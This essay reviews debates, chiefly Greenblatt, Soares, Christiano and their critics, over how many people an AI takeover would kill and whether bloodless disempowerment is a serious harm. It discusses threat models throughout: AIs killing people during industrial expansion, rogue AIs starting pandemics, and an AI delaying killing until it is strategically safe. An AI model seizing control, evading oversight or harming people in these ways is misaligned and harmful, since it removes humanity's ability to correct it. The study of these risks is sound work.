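These figures and the rival estimates are personal judgements, and no existing measurements would settle them. Greenblatt describes *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* as "pretty low-effort notes". In a later comment on the essay, he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people to about 35 per cent, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 per cent. His numbers are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than as a forecast.

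### What would it cost to spare people?

Industrial expansion causes the most deaths in Greenblatt's estimates, but he thinks an AI could avoid those deaths while giving up very little. It could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume building. He expects this to delay the expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month.

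An ambitious AI loses resources by waiting, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of the long-run resources. A comment on *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that a month's delay would lose only about a trillionth.

Preserving the Earth's environment would take more of the AIs' resources than preserving people, because the AIs would have to do more of their building in space. Greenblatt thinks it would still probably take less than a billionth of those resources. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth. An AI that cared very slightly about humans might therefore let the oceans boil and keep everyone in a shelter, which would be terrible even if nobody died.

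If an AI gives up this little by sparing people, an extremely weak wish to keep them alive could be enough. Greenblatt allows for some exceptions. An AI that valued everything 1 per cent less for each year of waiting would see a month's delay as losing about one part in 1,200 of everything it hoped for, more than 800,000 times a loss of one billionth. He adds that impatient AIs would also be less interested in taking over and more willing to make deals. Several AIs might be racing each other, so that any one that stopped to build shelters would lose much of its share to the others. Or an AI might never get round to protecting people, just as human organisations are bad at doing easy good deeds that have nothing to do with their main business.

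### Would slight care be enough?

One commenter on Greenblatt's essay objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean devoting a small share of your resources to it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 per cent of it on apples. Similarly, if an AI has to give up one galaxy out of a billion to preserve the Earth, and it would rather have that galaxy than the humans, it will take the galaxy even though it could have the other 999,999,999 anyway.

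*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* makes a similar point with an analogy to money. If the billionaire Bernard Arnault gave a stranger $77, he would give up about the same share of his $170 billion as an AI that had enclosed the Sun would give up of its sunlight by leaving Earth its portion. Arnault's wealth doesn't mean he will send a stranger $77, because he would also have to want to.

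Greenblatt replied that an AI could care about humans in two ways. It might compare them with the best other use of the same resources, and he accepts that humans could then lose out. Or it might be willing to give up a tiny share of whatever it has, even after learning that it is immensely rich. He considers this second kind of caring fairly natural because people often show it. For example, he doubts that most people would kill a planet of aliens for their resources if leaving them alone meant giving up almost nothing. Other commenters thought he was generalising too much from humans, whose minds developed very differently.

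A reader of the version on Redwood's own site described an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing 8 billion people would be a loss of 8 billion, so this AI wouldn't kill them to get one more star. The reader expected it to slow its industry down to keep them alive. But our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so if the delay put even one galaxy like ours out of its reach, the AI would gain 100 trillion by letting everyone die. Its concern for humans would therefore protect them only when it had little to gain from their deaths.

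The chance that an AI would care at all is just as uncertain. Greenblatt puts it at about 85 per cent. He includes AIs that have no fondness for humans but expect other beings to reward them for keeping humans alive. The reward might come from aliens the AI meets one day, or through *acausal trade*, in which two parties that can't communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Greenblatt told another commenter that he guessed 60 per cent of his optimism came from these two kinds of trade.

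The reader on Redwood's site agreed with the outline of this argument but gave only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI would care about humans even a little. Greenblatt puts that chance at 85 per cent and thinks slight care would be enough about 80 per cent of the time, which gives people roughly a 70 per cent chance of surviving industrial expansion. With 12.5 per cent, the midpoint of the reader's range, their chance falls to about 10 per cent. Two people who accept the same argument can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they make different guesses about whether a future AI would care at all.

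### Soares and Christiano

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, MIRI's Nate Soares considers an AI that doesn't care about people at all. The AI could take the energy in living things as well as the Sun's. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. Soares also thinks getting rid of humans would be easier than watching them well enough to stop them building a rival AI.

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that a takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the chance is more like 50 per cent than 99. He wanted Soares to say how much an AI would gain by killing people, and guessed that the gain was between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. When killing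 people gains so little, Christiano argues, even a tiny preference for or against their survival will matter more than the resources.

Another commenter replied to Soares's point about watching people, arguing that several superintelligent AI guards per person would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep that person alive. The commenter added that even the energy to keep people alive is a tiny share of what the AI would own.

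Soares then narrowed his claim, saying that the essay was only about a completely indifferent AI and that expecting AI to kill everyone also requires an argument that it won't care about us. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he expected such an AI to build an improved version of whatever it liked about us, which he counts as killing us. He and Christiano therefore disagree mainly about whether a real AI would be indifferent and, if not, whether it would care about the people who actually exist.

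Opinions on this can change quickly. Another commenter in the same discussion first gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, but later lowered it to about 20 per cent.

### Would a more capable AI kill fewer people?

Christiano and Greenblatt both expect weaker AIs to kill more people while taking over. A weak AI might have to threaten people and carry out its threats, or kill them to protect itself. A much stronger AI could protect itself in other ways. If they are right, a more capable AI could both lose less in a takeover and kill fewer people, at least until it had won.

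Greenblatt adds that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one would gain from starting a pandemic. Safety measures that only postponed a takeover could still save lives by preventing some of these attempts.

Greenblatt finds some reassurance in human coups, which usually kill a small part of the population. Commenters objected that coup leaders want a population to govern, while an AI wouldn't need one. Greenblatt answered that rulers who get their income from minerals don't need many citizens either. One critic pointed out that these rulers still have to sell the minerals, and mass murder could lead other countries to stop buying. An AI that controlled the whole world wouldn't face that risk, because it would have no foreign customers.

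The *AI 2027* scenario shows why great capability doesn't guarantee restraint. As Greenblatt notes, killing people earlier in the story would have added risk and might have provoked a stronger response, so the AI had good reason to wait. By the time it killed them, its advantage was so large that doing so made almost no difference to its chance of success, and it had no strategic reason either to kill them or to spare them.

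Another of Greenblatt's critics argued in 2026 that superintelligent AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. The critic gave a 63 per cent chance that it would kill less than 1 per cent of people, a 29 per cent chance that it would kill everyone or everyone except a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo, and an 8 per cent chance of anything in between.

The critic thinks that people would fight desperately if they saw the oceans about to boil, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Societies also tend to hold out until their defences fail and then suffer enormous losses. A pandemic becomes much deadlier once hospitals are full, and massacres can follow the defeat of an army. Similarly, about half of fatal airliner accidents kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would do that. The critic also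 doubts that an AI would calmly compare human lives with galaxies, since today's models mostly defy people after slipping into a confused or malicious persona.

The argument about resistance works best for an AI with a narrow lead. An AI that could guard every human with trivial effort would not need to exterminate them to end their resistance. The comparison with plane crashes is weaker, because an AI, unlike a crash, could stop partway, as soon as people were no longer a threat. Still, the point about failing defences is a good reason to doubt that deaths would rise smoothly with the strength of an attack.

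The critic calculates that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average, much more than Greenblatt's estimate of 50 per cent. The critic seems to count an outcome as a takeover only if it kills more than 1 per cent of people. That happens in 37 per cent of the critic's cases, and the average across them is 89 per cent if half of humanity dies in the middle group. If AI also took over in another 20 per cent of cases while killing almost nobody, the average would fall to about 58 per cent. Much of the gap between the two estimates could therefore come from how likely each writer thinks a takeover with almost no deaths is, or from whether they count it as a takeover.

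### Is a bloodless loss of control a serious harm?

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. *Domination* means AI has illegitimate power over them. A basketball coach can give players orders without dominating them, because the players have agreed to the arrangement and it helps their careers. *Incapacitation* means people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form social connections. *Disenfranchisement* means humans no longer influence the direction of civilisation as a whole.

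Humans could suffer one of these harms without the others. Bales imagines that AIs build a civilisation across the Milky Way and leave most of the Earth's resources to humans. People might run a flourishing society on Earth, but they would have no say in nearly all of what the AIs' civilisation did.

Bales argues that the worst outcomes mostly depend on AIs having goals that cover huge scales and long periods. An AI with limited goals would have little reason to control civilisation. An AI with unlimited goals might treat even minor human interference as a threat, or make people work as hard as possible. He also points out that an AI might want to rule people only if its abilities fell within a certain range. A less capable AI couldn't rule them, and a more capable one wouldn't need their labour or fear their resistance.

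A very capable AI might therefore not bother to control people, but it could still take the land and energy they need to live.

Bales mostly sets aside the question of whether disempowerment is bad. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that in republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy, people are unfree whenever someone else has arbitrary power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. By that standard, humans would lose their freedom as soon as an AI gained unchecked power over them, however kindly it behaved. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) goes further, arguing that no reward can adequately compensate for a loss of autonomy. On this view, there is reason to free even a slave who is happy.

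Others are less worried, because groups have often lost power without becoming worse off. The industrial revolution weakened the aristocracy, but many aristocrats continued to live very well. However, they still had a say in government, and their descendants could share in the power that others had gained. Humans ruled by an AI might have no way to regain power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats a permanent loss of power as a catastrophe distinct from extinction, even if people survive and prosper.

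The prosperity might not last either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people in a state run by AI could end up struggling to keep basic autonomy and dignity. If the AI's goals changed, or it found a better use for what humans had, people couldn't stop it. A takeover that looked mild at first could do severe harm years later without any further fighting.

People who follow these debates disagree about how bad disempowerment would be. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, which had only 21 respondents, about 80 per cent did not count it as doom. The pollster did, at least if AI prevented humans from settling space, because this would greatly reduce the value of the long-run future. Another participant doubted that the milder outcomes could last, since people who are powerless, worthless to their rulers and in the way tend to end up dead.

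Soares also cares more about the long-run future than about exactly what happens to the people alive today, so to him a bloodless takeover is nearly as great a loss as extinction. A commenter replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. By that standard, a bloodless takeover is much better than a deadly one, but it is still a serious harm because everyone's safety would depend on the continued goodwill of an AI they could not remove or resist.

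### Mistakes in both directions

An AI that could take over easily might still do humans great harm. Even an AI that gained control by persuasion alone could later let its factories make the Earth uninhabitable. Sparing people may become easier as takeover does, but the AI would still need a reason to spare them.

A takeover that killed billions of people would not necessarily do the AI much damage. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. Such a war could destroy most of an AI's data centres, whereas industrial expansion that killed everyone might save the AI a month.

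A government that expected the number of human deaths to deter an AI would overestimate its own safety. To deter the AI, the government would have to threaten something the AI valued. It would also have to protect people directly to save lives, for example with vaccines and stores of food.
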